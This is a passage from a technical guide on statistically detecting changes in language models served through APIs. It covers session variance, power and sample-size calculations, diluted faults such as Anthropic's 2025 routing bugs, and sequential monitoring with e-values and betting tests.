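| Unlimited | 0% | 1.96 | 2.0 |

In the refusal example, session averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.04 points, slightly more than one because each average also has some sampling error. If five baseline sessions gave exactly this standard deviation, the rise from 10% to 13% would have a $t$ of 2.6 and would not be significant, though it would be with 20 sessions. The calculation assumes that the session averages are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, which a tester can hardly check with only five.

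### Shuffling whole sessions

A permutation test doesn't assume a bell curve, but the tester has to shuffle the right units. Leshin et al. and Chauvin et al. shuffle individual responses. This mixes answers from different sessions, so if sessions differ, the shuffled groups resemble each other more than two real sessions would. In the refusal example, this test would lead to the same conclusion as the $z$ of 7.

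The alternative is to keep each session's answers together and shuffle only the session labels, which makes the test much coarser. With four sessions in March and four in April, there are 70 possible splits. Each has a mirror image with the same distance, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. The test can reject at the 0.05 level only if the actual split gives a larger distance than every other split except its mirror image, and it can never reject at the 0.01 level. With five sessions in each month, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.008.

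*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, had the same limit when it permuted groups of prompts. With only two groups on each side, the p-value could not fall below 1/3.

A long baseline can make up for having few new sessions. One new session and 99 baseline sessions can be arranged in 100 ways, so the p-value can be as low as 0.01.

Shuffling sessions also requires that they be interchangeable if nothing has changed. They aren't if all the March sessions took place at night and all the April sessions at midday. Sessions an hour apart may share a machine or a busy period, so it can be safer to treat a whole day as one unit. If sessions differ only by sampling error, the tester can go back to shuffling individual answers, which gives finer p-values.

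### Calibrating the test on an unchanged model

All these methods rest on assumptions, so the tester should check the finished test on data without a change. This is a baseline-against-baseline comparison:

1. Collect many sessions from a model known to be unchanged, at different hours, on weekdays and weekends, and at busy and quiet times.
2. Compare pairs of these sessions using exactly the procedure planned for the real test, including the number of answers and the time between sessions.
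3. Count how often the test reports a change. At a significance level of 0.05, it should do so in about 5% of comparisons.

With 100 independent comparisons, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a rate of 8% would not be alarming. Pairs that reuse sessions add less information than the same number of independent comparisons would. Twenty sessions form 190 pairs, but only ten pairs can be formed without using a session twice.

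Comparisons of an unaltered model with itself must include the kind of variation that the real test will meet. Chauvin and colleagues imitated a busy server in such comparisons but drew all the outputs from one pool, so they could not detect differences between days. *The Dice Roll Method* checked for drift in data from just 36 minutes and states that the results support stability for that period only. One of its drift measures, the population stability index, had a median of 0.63, although another test found no drift. Analysts often treat 0.25 as a major shift, but that conventional threshold didn't apply because the index compared sets of only five answers.

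Even a week-long baseline may be too short, because outputs can vary with the date in the system prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed only that date and counted how many answers switched between right and wrong. Moving the date by one day typically switched 4.3% of them, about as many as changing the batch size did. For Llama models, a one-day move switched about half as many answers as a move between two dates from a wider range, apparently because their output depends mostly on the month. A baseline collected entirely in March would miss that variation, and the first fingerprint in April could raise a false alarm.

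Lowering the significance level is a poor remedy for a test that rejects too often. In the refusal example, a test that counts only sampling error would reject 57% of baseline-against-baseline comparisons at a level of 0.05, and 34% at 0.001. The tester should first look for causes that can be removed, such as a date in the prompt or the missing space that distorted the Hamming test's result in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The test can then account for any remaining variation by comparing session averages, shuffling whole sessions, or taking the threshold directly from the baseline distances. Chauvin and colleagues' rule of 12 standard deviations for commercial endpoints similarly relies on each endpoint's own history. After any adjustment, the tester needs to check the false-alarm rate on fresh sessions, because a threshold will look accurate on the data used to set it.

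A test that rejects too rarely, like Zhu and colleagues' Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, raises few false alarms but probably misses changes that a properly calibrated version would detect.

Testers can rarely be sure that a commercial endpoint served the same model throughout the baseline period. Running open weights on their own machine removes this doubt, but it also removes the variation caused by the provider's load and routing. To check a commercial baseline for a change, testers can compare every session with every other and arrange the distances by date. Ordinary variation should produce both large and small distances throughout the period. If the sessions before a certain day resemble each other, and so do those after it, but the two groups differ, the endpoint probably changed on that day. Testers should then split the baseline there, because counting the jump as normal variance would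 hide later changes of the same size.

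## How many samples does a reliable verdict need?

A baseline-against-baseline comparison shows how often a test raises false alarms, but a test with the right false-alarm rate can still miss most real changes. The share it misses depends largely on the number of answers. The tester can work out how many answers are needed in advance, after deciding how small a change the test should detect.

### Comparing two rates

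Suppose a model refuses 5% of requests and the tester wants to detect a rise to 8%. With $n$ independent answers in each group, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

At a significance level of 0.05, the test rejects when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Setting $p_2-p_1$ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

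$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

For 5% and 8%, that is about 1,060 answers in each group.

| Rise in refusals | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 8,200 |
| 5% to 8% | 1,060 |
| 5% to 10% | 430 |
| 5% to 15% | 140 |
| 45% to 48% | 4,300 |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. The last row requires more answers than the second because rates near 50% fluctuate more. A significance level of 0.01 would raise the 1,060 figure to about 1,570, and 90% power would instead raise it to about 1,410.

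The formula also gives the smallest rise that the test can reliably detect with a given number of answers. With 100 answers per group, a rate of 5% would have to rise to about 17% for the test to detect the change 80% of the time. The test would detect a rise to 8% only about 14% of the time.

Distances between fingerprints have no such simple formula, but the tester can simulate the whole procedure. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers a simulation alongside the formula for cases where scores are not independent. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) used simulation instead of a formula because its data came from only 12 groups. It simulated the experiment 1,000 times for each effect size and counted how often the test rejected the null hypothesis. For a fingerprint, the tester could replace some stored answers with answers from a quantised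 copy of the model and count how often the planned test detects the change.

Sample sizes planned from small pilots tend to be too small. IRIS, the method based on random choices that did poorly in Fang and colleagues' comparison, sets its sample size from a pilot. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, used it to plan tests with 90% power to detect a provider that sends 30% of requests to another model. The plans called for 112 requests on average, but power averaged only 73%, and fewer than a fifth of the 258 pairs of models reached the 90% target. Each plan relied on about 33 answers for calibration.

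### Correlated answers

The 1,060 answers have to be independent. If they come in groups of $m$, and two answers from the same group have a correlation of $\rho$, the tester needs more by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Even a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias a model's judgments, collected 8,387 scores on 63 items, or about 133 per item. At that group size, a within-item correlation of only 0.066 produced a design effect of 9.7, so the scores carried about as much information as 870 independent ones.

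Sessions have the same effect. At the 0.1% correlation from the earlier example of refusals in two sessions, $n$ answers from one session are worth $n/(1+(n-1)\times 0.001)$ independent answers. This never exceeds 1,000, so no single session, however long, could replace 1,060 independent answers. The tester would need about 2,250 answers in total with two sessions per group, 1,340 with five and 1,120 with 20. With only a few sessions, the tester would need even more answers to allow for uncertainty in the variance between sessions.

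### More prompts or more answers per prompt?

The best division depends on what the tester wants to claim. Without the session term, the variance of an average score over $P$ prompts with $K$ answers each is

$$\frac{K\,\sigma_a^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{PK}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ is again the variance between prompts and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance among answers to the same prompt. For a claim about all prompts of a certain kind, both terms count. With a fixed number of requests $PK$, the variance is smallest when $K$ is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for its own measure, provided that new prompts cost nothing.

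Good prompts often do cost something. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and an answer costs $c_g$, the best number of answers per prompt is

$$K^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,c_p}{\sigma_a^2\,c_g}}$$

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured these variances by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model's five answers were all right or all wrong on about 80% of the problems, so repetition added little. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Five answers per problem would have been the best choice only if a new problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as an answer. These figures are for a temperature of 0.3, and repetition should help more at higher temperatures.

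Other evidence also favours more questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on a general knowledge test to differences between questions, so its procedure adds questions first and then alternative wordings. Spreading repeats evenly is not always best. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between repeated runs to bound the error. With 1,100 outputs per model for each method, its intervals were typically 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

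For an alarm about the tester's own prompts, only $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/(PK)$ remains, so the precision of the average depends only on the total number of answers. The formula for two rates can also overstate how many answers are needed, because it treats stable differences between prompts as noise. In Zhou and colleagues' data, an interval that ignored the grouping by problem was about twice the correct width for those 99 problems and about half the correct width for new problems.

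A verdict on an individual prompt still requires repeated answers. Suppose a model never refused a certain prompt before and now refuses it half the time. With five answers from before and five from after, Fisher's exact test reaches significance only if at least four of the later answers are refusals, which happens 19% of the time. With 20 answers from each period, the test would detect the change 99% of the time. *The Dice Roll Method* gives similar figures for comparing how many brands a model recommends. Five answers per question gave a 15% to 23% chance of detecting even large effects, and an 80% chance required 15 to 25 answers.

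Collecting more answers improves accuracy more reliably than collecting longer ones. Zhang and colleagues asked three sizes of one model for random strings of 16 to 256 symbols. The accuracy of identifying a model's size from one answer varied between 83% and 100%, with no consistent trend as the strings got longer, but accuracy rose steadily with the number of separate requests.

### Baseline and new sample

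If the variance of a single answer is $\sigma^2$, the difference between a baseline of $n_0$ answers and a new sample of $n_1$ has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)$$

With 1,000 baseline answers and 50 new ones, as in the audits by Miao and colleagues, the bracketed term is 0.021. It would be 0.020 if the baseline were known perfectly, so the finite baseline adds only 5% to the variance, and enlarging it would barely help. The test is limited mainly by the 50 new answers, and would detect a rise in refusals from 5% to 8% only about a fifth of the time.

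For a single comparison, 1,000 and 50 would be a wasteful split. Dividing the same 1,050 requests equally would cut the variance by a factor of 5.5. A large baseline pays off when the tester reuses it. If the tester plans $k$ checks against one baseline, the best use of a fixed total is

$$n_0=\sqrt{k}\;n_1$$

so a baseline 20 times the size of each new sample suits about 400 checks. This assumes that the baseline covers enough sessions for its answers to count as nearly independent.

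### Claude's faults in 2025

These calculations assume that a change affects every request. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs damaged some of Claude's answers and left others untouched. Anthropic described them in its postmortem that September:

- **Routing error.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could accept much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and completed it on its own service and Google's by 16 September, with Amazon's still to follow.
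- **Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use Google's chips. They occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- **Compiler bug.** New code for choosing tokens, deployed on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), exposed a fault that sometimes discarded the most probable token. Whether it appeared depended on the batch size and even on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic removed the code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

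About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's service, the misrouted share never exceeded 0.18%.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic also concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

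Chauvin and colleagues note that the bugs went undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. But for the first 24 days, the routing error affected only about 0.8% of requests, which is far harder to detect.

### How dilution multiplies the sample size

If a fraction $w$ of requests gets altered answers, the average difference shrinks from $\delta$ to $w\delta$. The required sample therefore grows by a factor of about $1/w^2$, as long as the variance stays about the same. When $w$ is 16%, the factor is about 39.

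Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so suppose accuracy on some programming problems was 60% on the right servers and 50% on the wrong ones. If all requests went to the wrong servers, detecting the drop would take about 385 answers per group. If 16% did, overall accuracy would fall only to 58.4%, and detecting the drop would take about 14,800 answers per group. At 0.8%, it would take 5.9 million. Running 500 problems once before and once after the change would detect the 16% misrouting only about 8% of the time, barely above the test's false-alarm rate.

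Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, observed this loss of power in Gao and colleagues' test. When 8-bit copies of large Llama models supplied a fifth of the answers, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same rate as if it had raised alarms at random.

Looking for individual answers that the original model would hardly ever give is much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues call such answers "tells". If an altered answer is a tell with probability $q$, the chance of finding at least one in $m$ answers is

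$$1-(1-wq)^m$$

This reaches 95% when $m$ is about $3/(wq)$, so the sample grows with $1/w$ instead of $1/w^2$.

| Share of requests affected | Sample needed to compare averages | Sample needed to find a tell |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 |
| 16% | 39 | 6 |
| 5% | 400 | 20 |
| 0.8% | 15,600 | 125 |

The values in each column are relative to that column's value for a complete change. Thai characters in an English answer are an obvious sign of a change. If one answer in 1,000 contained them, a sample of 3,000 would probably include at least one such answer, although average accuracy would hardly move. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

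Most substitute models give subtler signs that the original model also produces now and then. The tester then has to show that these signs have become more frequent, and the number of requests needed moves back towards $1/w^2$. Zhang and colleagues tested this on mixtures of real answers from 17 models, with 80 requests per audit. They detected 11% of mixtures with a 5% share of substitute answers, 30% with a 10% share, 67% with 20% and 85% with 30%. These rates exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, whose answers were too hard to tell apart. In *API-TAIL*, which also counts unusual answers, doubling the requests from 200 to 400 raised the detection rate for a 10% share from 33% to 62% for one pair of closely related Qwen models.

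The tester's requests must also take the same route as other users' requests. An evaluation that bypasses the router cannot detect a routing error, no matter how many answers the tester collects. For this reason, Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### When routing keeps a user on one server

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. A tester whose requests all go to one server sees either the full change or none of it. If 16% of sessions land on faulty servers, a tester who uses only one session will miss the fault 84% of the time, no matter how many answers they collect.

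The tester needs more sessions, because each one is a fresh chance to reach a faulty server. With ten sessions, the chance that at least one reaches a faulty server is 83%. If only 0.8% of sessions are affected, the tester needs about 200 for an 80% chance.

Sticky routing can reduce the number of answers needed to detect a change if the tester examines each session separately. In the programming example, if the baseline is large and sessions otherwise behave alike, 12 sessions of about 330 answers each would give 80% power, even after a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests. That is about 4,000 new answers in total, whereas a test of the overall average would need about 7,400 independently routed answers.

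Pooling the answers without accounting for sessions makes the verdict less reliable. Zhang and colleagues simulated a service that sent 30% of its traffic to a substitute, with 80 requests per audit. When the service chose a model separately for each request, the test always detected the substitute. When it kept the same model for about 16 requests in a row, detection fell to 77%. The nominal 95% confidence interval for the substitute's share contained the true value only 35% of the time, because its formula assumed independent requests.

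### What a non-significant result supports

Suppose a tester observes refusal rates of 5% and 6%. The p-value is about 0.76 with 100 answers in each group and about 0.33 with 1,000 in each. The smaller test has the higher p-value, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed. Its 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.3, while the larger test's runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 3.

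A confidence interval shows which changes the data can exclude, and a power calculation made in advance shows which changes the test would probably detect. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) points out that repeating the power calculation afterwards with the observed effect adds nothing, because it only restates the p-value. That study of AI code editing also concludes that one of its comparisons could neither show nor rule out an effect of 27.6 points, because the smallest effect detectable with 80% power was 34.9 points. But 80% is a convention, and by the usual formula the comparison would still have detected an effect of 27.6 points about 60% of the time.

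To support a claim that the model has not changed by more than a tolerable amount, the tester can run an equivalence test. This reverses the usual burden of proof:

1. Before collecting data, the tester states a margin, such as 3 percentage points.
2. The tester then tests two null hypotheses, each at a level of 0.05: that the rate has risen by at least 3 points, and that it has fallen by at least 3 points.
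3. If the data reject both, the tester concludes that any change is smaller than the margin.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. With 1,000 answers per group, the interval in the example runs from −0.7 to +2.7, so the result supports equivalence. With 100, it runs from −4.3 to +6.3 and doesn't. If the true rate is 5% in both periods and the margin is $\Delta$, 80% power requires

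$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\times 2\times 0.05\times 0.95}{\Delta^2}$$

answers per group. That is about 900 for a margin of 3 points and 8,100 for a margin of 1 point.

The margin should depend on how the tester uses the model. For a distance between fingerprints, it could be the distance to a quantised copy that the tester has already found acceptable. An equivalence test of an average can still miss serious harm to a minority of users. In the programming example, sending 16% of requests to faulty servers lowers overall accuracy by only 1.6 points, which is within a 3-point margin, but each affected user gets a model that is 10 points less accurate.

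### Zero events

If a tester sees no harmful answers in 100 attempts, the true rate may still be above zero. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce no events in 5% of samples:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a fault never appears in 100 independent answers, its true rate could still be up to about 3%, and if it never appears in 3,000, up to 0.1%. The true rate could be higher if the answers are correlated. For example, 3,000 answers from one session provide little evidence about a fault that appears only at busy times.

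This rule of three also limits the search for tells. If none of 1,000 baseline answers contains a certain tell, the original model could still produce it up to 0.3% of the time. A tester who raises an alarm at the first tell can therefore send at most 16 new requests and be confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. With 10,000 baseline answers, the limit rises to 166. A check for rare answers that uses few new requests may therefore need a much larger baseline than a comparison of averages.

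### Why weak tests exaggerate

A test with low power usually misses a real change, and it tends to overstate the size of any change it does detect. In the earlier example, the true refusal rate rises from 5% to 8%. With 100 answers per group, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so only an observed difference of at least 6.8 points is significant. Any significant rise will therefore be more than twice the true rise of 3 points.

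| Answers per group | Power | Smallest significant rise, in points | Average significant rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| 300 | 32% | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| 1,060 | 80% | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 3,000 | over 99% | 1.2 | 3.0 |

These figures use the bell-curve approximation, which is rough for 100 answers. The exaggeration comes from selection. The observed difference averages the true 3 points across all possible samples, but the test picks out the samples in which chance made it larger.

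A tester who checks many endpoints with small samples and reports only the alarms will therefore overstate the size of the changes, even if every alarm is correct. The simplest remedy is to use one sample to detect a change and a fresh one to estimate its size. The tester should report the second estimate whether or not it is significant, because reporting only significant repeats would inflate the published estimates again.

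## How can a model be monitored repeatedly without piling up false alarms?

The sample sizes above are for a single comparison. A monitor makes a new comparison every day or every hour, and each one gives an unchanged model another chance to raise a false alarm. With 30 independent daily tests at a significance level of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79$$

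An hourly monitor runs 720 tests in 30 days, so even at a stricter significance level of 0.01, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 99.9%.

The Bonferroni correction would lower the significance level for each of the 30 daily tests to 0.0017. But it requires the tester to fix the number of tests in advance, and it does not combine evidence from different days, so a small change that gave a p-value of 0.02 every day for a month would go unreported.

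Pooling all the answers so far and retesting them each day accumulates evidence, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If a tester checks a growing sample after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, an unchanged model triggers a false alarm about 19% of the time. Ramdas and Wang (2024) point out in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that with unlimited checks a false alarm typically becomes certain, a problem known as "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

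### E-values and Ville's inequality

An e-value is a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, which here is that nothing has changed. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payoff of a one-unit bet against the null hypothesis. If nothing has changed, the payoff can be 20 or more at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the average payoff would exceed 1.

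Suppose a probe asks for a coin flip, and the unchanged model answers "heads" half the time. A tester who suspects that the share is now 60% can bet so that each "heads" pays 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each "tails" pays 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average payoff is 1 if nothing has changed and 1.04 if the suspicion is right. The tester reinvests everything after each answer, so the wealth after $t$ answers is the product

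$$M_t=e_1\times e_2\times\cdots\times e_t$$

Multiplying e-values is valid if each one has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier results. *E-values* (2019) gives the example of a series of laboratories, each making sure that its own e-value is valid given the results before it.

Under that condition, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the wealth ever becomes large:

$$\Pr\!\left(M_t\ge \tfrac1\alpha \text{ for some } t\right)\le\alpha$$

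According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Jean Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of ever winning the casino's entire capital. A tester who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 can therefore check as often as they like and stop whenever they like, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

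Checking continually can also save requests. Ramdas and Wang simulated a test of whether a coin lands heads 50% or 60% of the time, with both error rates at 5%. A fixed-size test needs 280 flips, while one that stopped as soon as the evidence was strong enough either way needed about 138 on average if the coin was fair and 139 if it was biased.

### Turning p-values into e-values

Fingerprint comparisons usually give p-values, which the tester has to convert. The obvious choice, $1/p$, is not an e-value because its average is infinite when nothing has changed. A decreasing function of $p$ works if the area under its curve between 0 and 1 is at most 1. One such function is

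$$e=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt p}$$

A p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. Two in a row multiply to 25, which passes the threshold of 20. If the second p-value is 0.5 instead, its e-value is 0.71, and the product falls from 5 to 3.5.

The conversion makes each single test less sensitive. One test can produce an e-value of 20 only if its p-value is 0.000625 or lower. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't produce a p-value that low if the tester adds one to both counts, so a new monitor would need at least two fingerprints to raise an alarm. Without that correction, the p-value can be zero, which makes the e-value infinite and raises an alarm immediately.

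The threshold of 20 is cautious, because the wealth usually overshoots it. With this formula and independent, evenly spread p-values, the wealth averages 40 when it first passes 20. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore 2.5%, and a threshold of 10 would keep it to 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a tester who commits to a maximum number of checks can lower the threshold further, but may lose the guarantee by continuing past that maximum.

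### Betting on a model's behaviour

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) bet directly on the model's answers instead of using p-values. Their test is intended for a company that keeps fine-tuning a model and wants to know whether the model's other behaviour has shifted, or for a regulator who certified a model and can now reach it only through the provider's endpoint.

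Their test needs a behaviour score, a function that rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. It works as follows:

1. The tester sends a new prompt to both the baseline model and the current model, and scores the two answers. Call the scores $b$ and $b'$.
2. A small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier prompts, converts each score into a value between −0.5 and 0.5. Training rewards it for giving high values to scores typical of the baseline model and low values to scores typical of the current one.
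3. The tester multiplies the wealth by

$$S=\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{\exp(\varepsilon)}$$

4. If the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, the tester reports a change. Otherwise the network also learns from the new scores, and the tester moves on to the next prompt.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is zero and the network gives 0.2 to harmless answers and −0.2 to toxic ones. If the baseline model's answer is harmless and the current model's is toxic, the wealth is multiplied by 1.4. In the opposite case it is multiplied by 0.6, and if both answers are of the same kind it stays the same. When the model has not changed, the two mixed cases are equally likely, so each bet leaves the wealth unchanged on average. This holds however well the network has learned, because its values are fixed before the new scores come in.

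The tolerance $\varepsilon$ lets the tester ignore small changes. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two distributions of scores is at most $\varepsilon$, where the distance is the largest average of $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ that any permitted network could achieve. Under this hypothesis, the top of the fraction averages at most $1+\varepsilon$, which never exceeds $\exp(\varepsilon)$, so Ville's inequality still applies. Richter and colleagues also prove that the test will eventually detect any larger change if the network learns fast enough. The proof doesn't give the number of prompts needed, so they measured it in experiments.

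### How many prompts the betting test needs

To study changes in toxicity, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small models, Llama-3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. They compared each version with its original at a significance level of 0.05, using up to 2,000 prompts in batches of 100, and repeated each test 48 times. For Llama, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect the more altered versions.

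In tests that compared each original model with itself on up to 4,000 prompts, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. Each rate comes from only 24 runs, so a single false alarm makes it 4.2%.

They also repeated an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the growing data after every 25 prompts. It raised four false alarms in 72 runs across the three models, compared with one for the betting test. Chance could easily explain that difference. The experiment probably understates how often repeated testing raises false alarms, since 160 checks of a growing sample would normally produce at least one in roughly 40% of runs. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test assumes independent samples, but here both sets of answers came from the same prompts, which makes them more alike and the test less likely to report a difference.

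Richter and colleagues chose a tolerance by measuring how far Llama's toxicity scores moved when they changed only its sampling settings, including a rise in temperature from 0.7 to 1.2. The distance was 0.0038. They then fine-tuned Llama on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation or mathematics, and average toxicity rose in all five versions. One of them, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version of Llama trained to refuse less. At a tolerance of 0.0038, the test flagged all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. It flagged fewer at higher tolerances, as intended.

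The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret, though. For the more heavily altered models, the estimated distance rose as the network received more training data and was still rising when the data ran out. A tester who sets $\varepsilon$ from such an estimate doesn't know exactly which changes the test will ignore.

The translation experiments show how much the choice of tolerance matters. Richter and colleagues scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama-3 8B's average from 0.168 to 0.177, and they set the tolerance to the corresponding distance, 0.0072. When they replaced Llama with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, the test detected the change in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts.

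With larger models, the test detected no change in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts. Worked examples raised Llama-3 70B's average translation score from 0.079 to 0.121, which led to a much higher tolerance of 0.060. The replacement, Aya-23-35B, averaged 0.123. By this standard, swapping in a different model was tolerable because it affected the translation scores about as much as a better prompt did.

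The test covers only behaviour the tester has thought to score. Richter and colleagues say it isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which show up only after a special trigger. Random errors in the score increase the number of prompts the test needs, but in their experiments it eventually reached the same detection rates as without them.

It also needs answers from the baseline model throughout monitoring, and the provider may have withdrawn that model. An outside tester could collect baseline answers to several thousand prompts in advance and use each one once. At 100 prompts a day, 4,000 stored answers would last 40 days.

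### Stability Monitor

Leshin and colleagues' monitoring system, Stability Monitor, uses energy distance to compare each new fingerprint with the baseline. It converts the resulting p-value into an e-value and adds this to the evidence collected so far. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and adopts the latest fingerprint as the new baseline. The paper gives neither the conversion formula nor the threshold.

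In the controlled experiments described earlier, Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change, such as replacing Qwen with Llama or reducing the precision of Qwen2.5-14B from 16 to 8 bits. Four of them raised an alarm at the next fingerprint, but lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to raise one. Each change produced exactly one alarm, after which the monitor adopted the new baseline and raised no more.

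The temperature result shows how weak evidence can accumulate. If the monitor had used the formula above with a threshold of 20, a typical p-value of about 0.18 would have been enough to raise an alarm after 18 fingerprints, even if none of the 18 comparisons was significant by itself.

These experiments give much less evidence about false alarms. Leshin and colleagues report no error rates over repeated runs, and a few fingerprints without alarms before each change cannot show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm in a month. The best evidence is that the monitor raised no alarms at Moonshot's own Kimi-K2 endpoint. At DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint raised an alarm. The baseline moved each time, so successive fingerprints must have kept differing from each other, which rules out a single lasting change as the explanation.

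The system also compares providers with each other. It measures how far each provider's fingerprints are from the pooled fingerprints of all the others, then divides that distance by the median across providers. This comparison needs no baseline from an earlier date, but it can't detect a change that all providers make at the same time.

### Many p-values from one baseline

Stability Monitor compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline until it raises an alarm, so all the comparisons share the baseline's sampling error. If the model has not changed, a low p-value on Monday suggests that the baseline is unusual, which makes a low p-value on Tuesday more likely. Tuesday's e-value can then have an expected value above 1 given Monday's result, which breaks the condition for multiplying e-values.

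Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, prove that a shared reference sample has this effect in a related problem, where each p-value concerns a single new data point. They combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which assumes independence. With three times as many new points as reference points, a test at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of about 20.5% in large samples. As the number of new points per reference point grows, the rate approaches 50%.

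Error in the baseline can make a false alarm inevitable. Suppose the fingerprint is a single average, the baseline is the same size as each new fingerprint, and sampling error is the only source of variation. With $e=0.5/\sqrt p$, the wealth tends to grow without limit if the baseline is more than about 1.4 standard errors from the true average, which happens with about 16% of baselines. An unchanged endpoint with such a baseline will eventually raise a false alarm, although the threshold of 20 was supposed to limit the chance to 5%. If the baseline is off by two standard errors, the alarm typically comes after about nine fingerprints.

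A larger baseline nearly solves the problem if it covers many sessions. When the baseline is 20 times the size of each new fingerprint, fewer than one in 1,000 baselines is far enough off to keep the wealth growing.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) also reuses one reference sample and proves that its false-alarm guarantee holds in the limit as that sample grows. In the paper's experiments, 30 reference examples were enough to keep false alarms under control. This is consistent with the 16% figure because the method compares one new example at a time with all 30, whereas Stability Monitor's baseline is no larger than each new fingerprint.

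Other remedies restore the condition exactly. A tester can collect fresh baseline answers for each comparison, as in the test by Richter and colleagues. The tester can also compare each new fingerprint with all the earlier ones pooled together. If nothing has changed and the sessions are interchangeable, a low p-value one day then doesn't make a low one more likely the next.

Averaging the e-values instead of multiplying them is valid however they depend on each other. But the average of 30 e-values of 5 is only 5, so repeated weak evidence never adds up to an alarm.

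### Control charts

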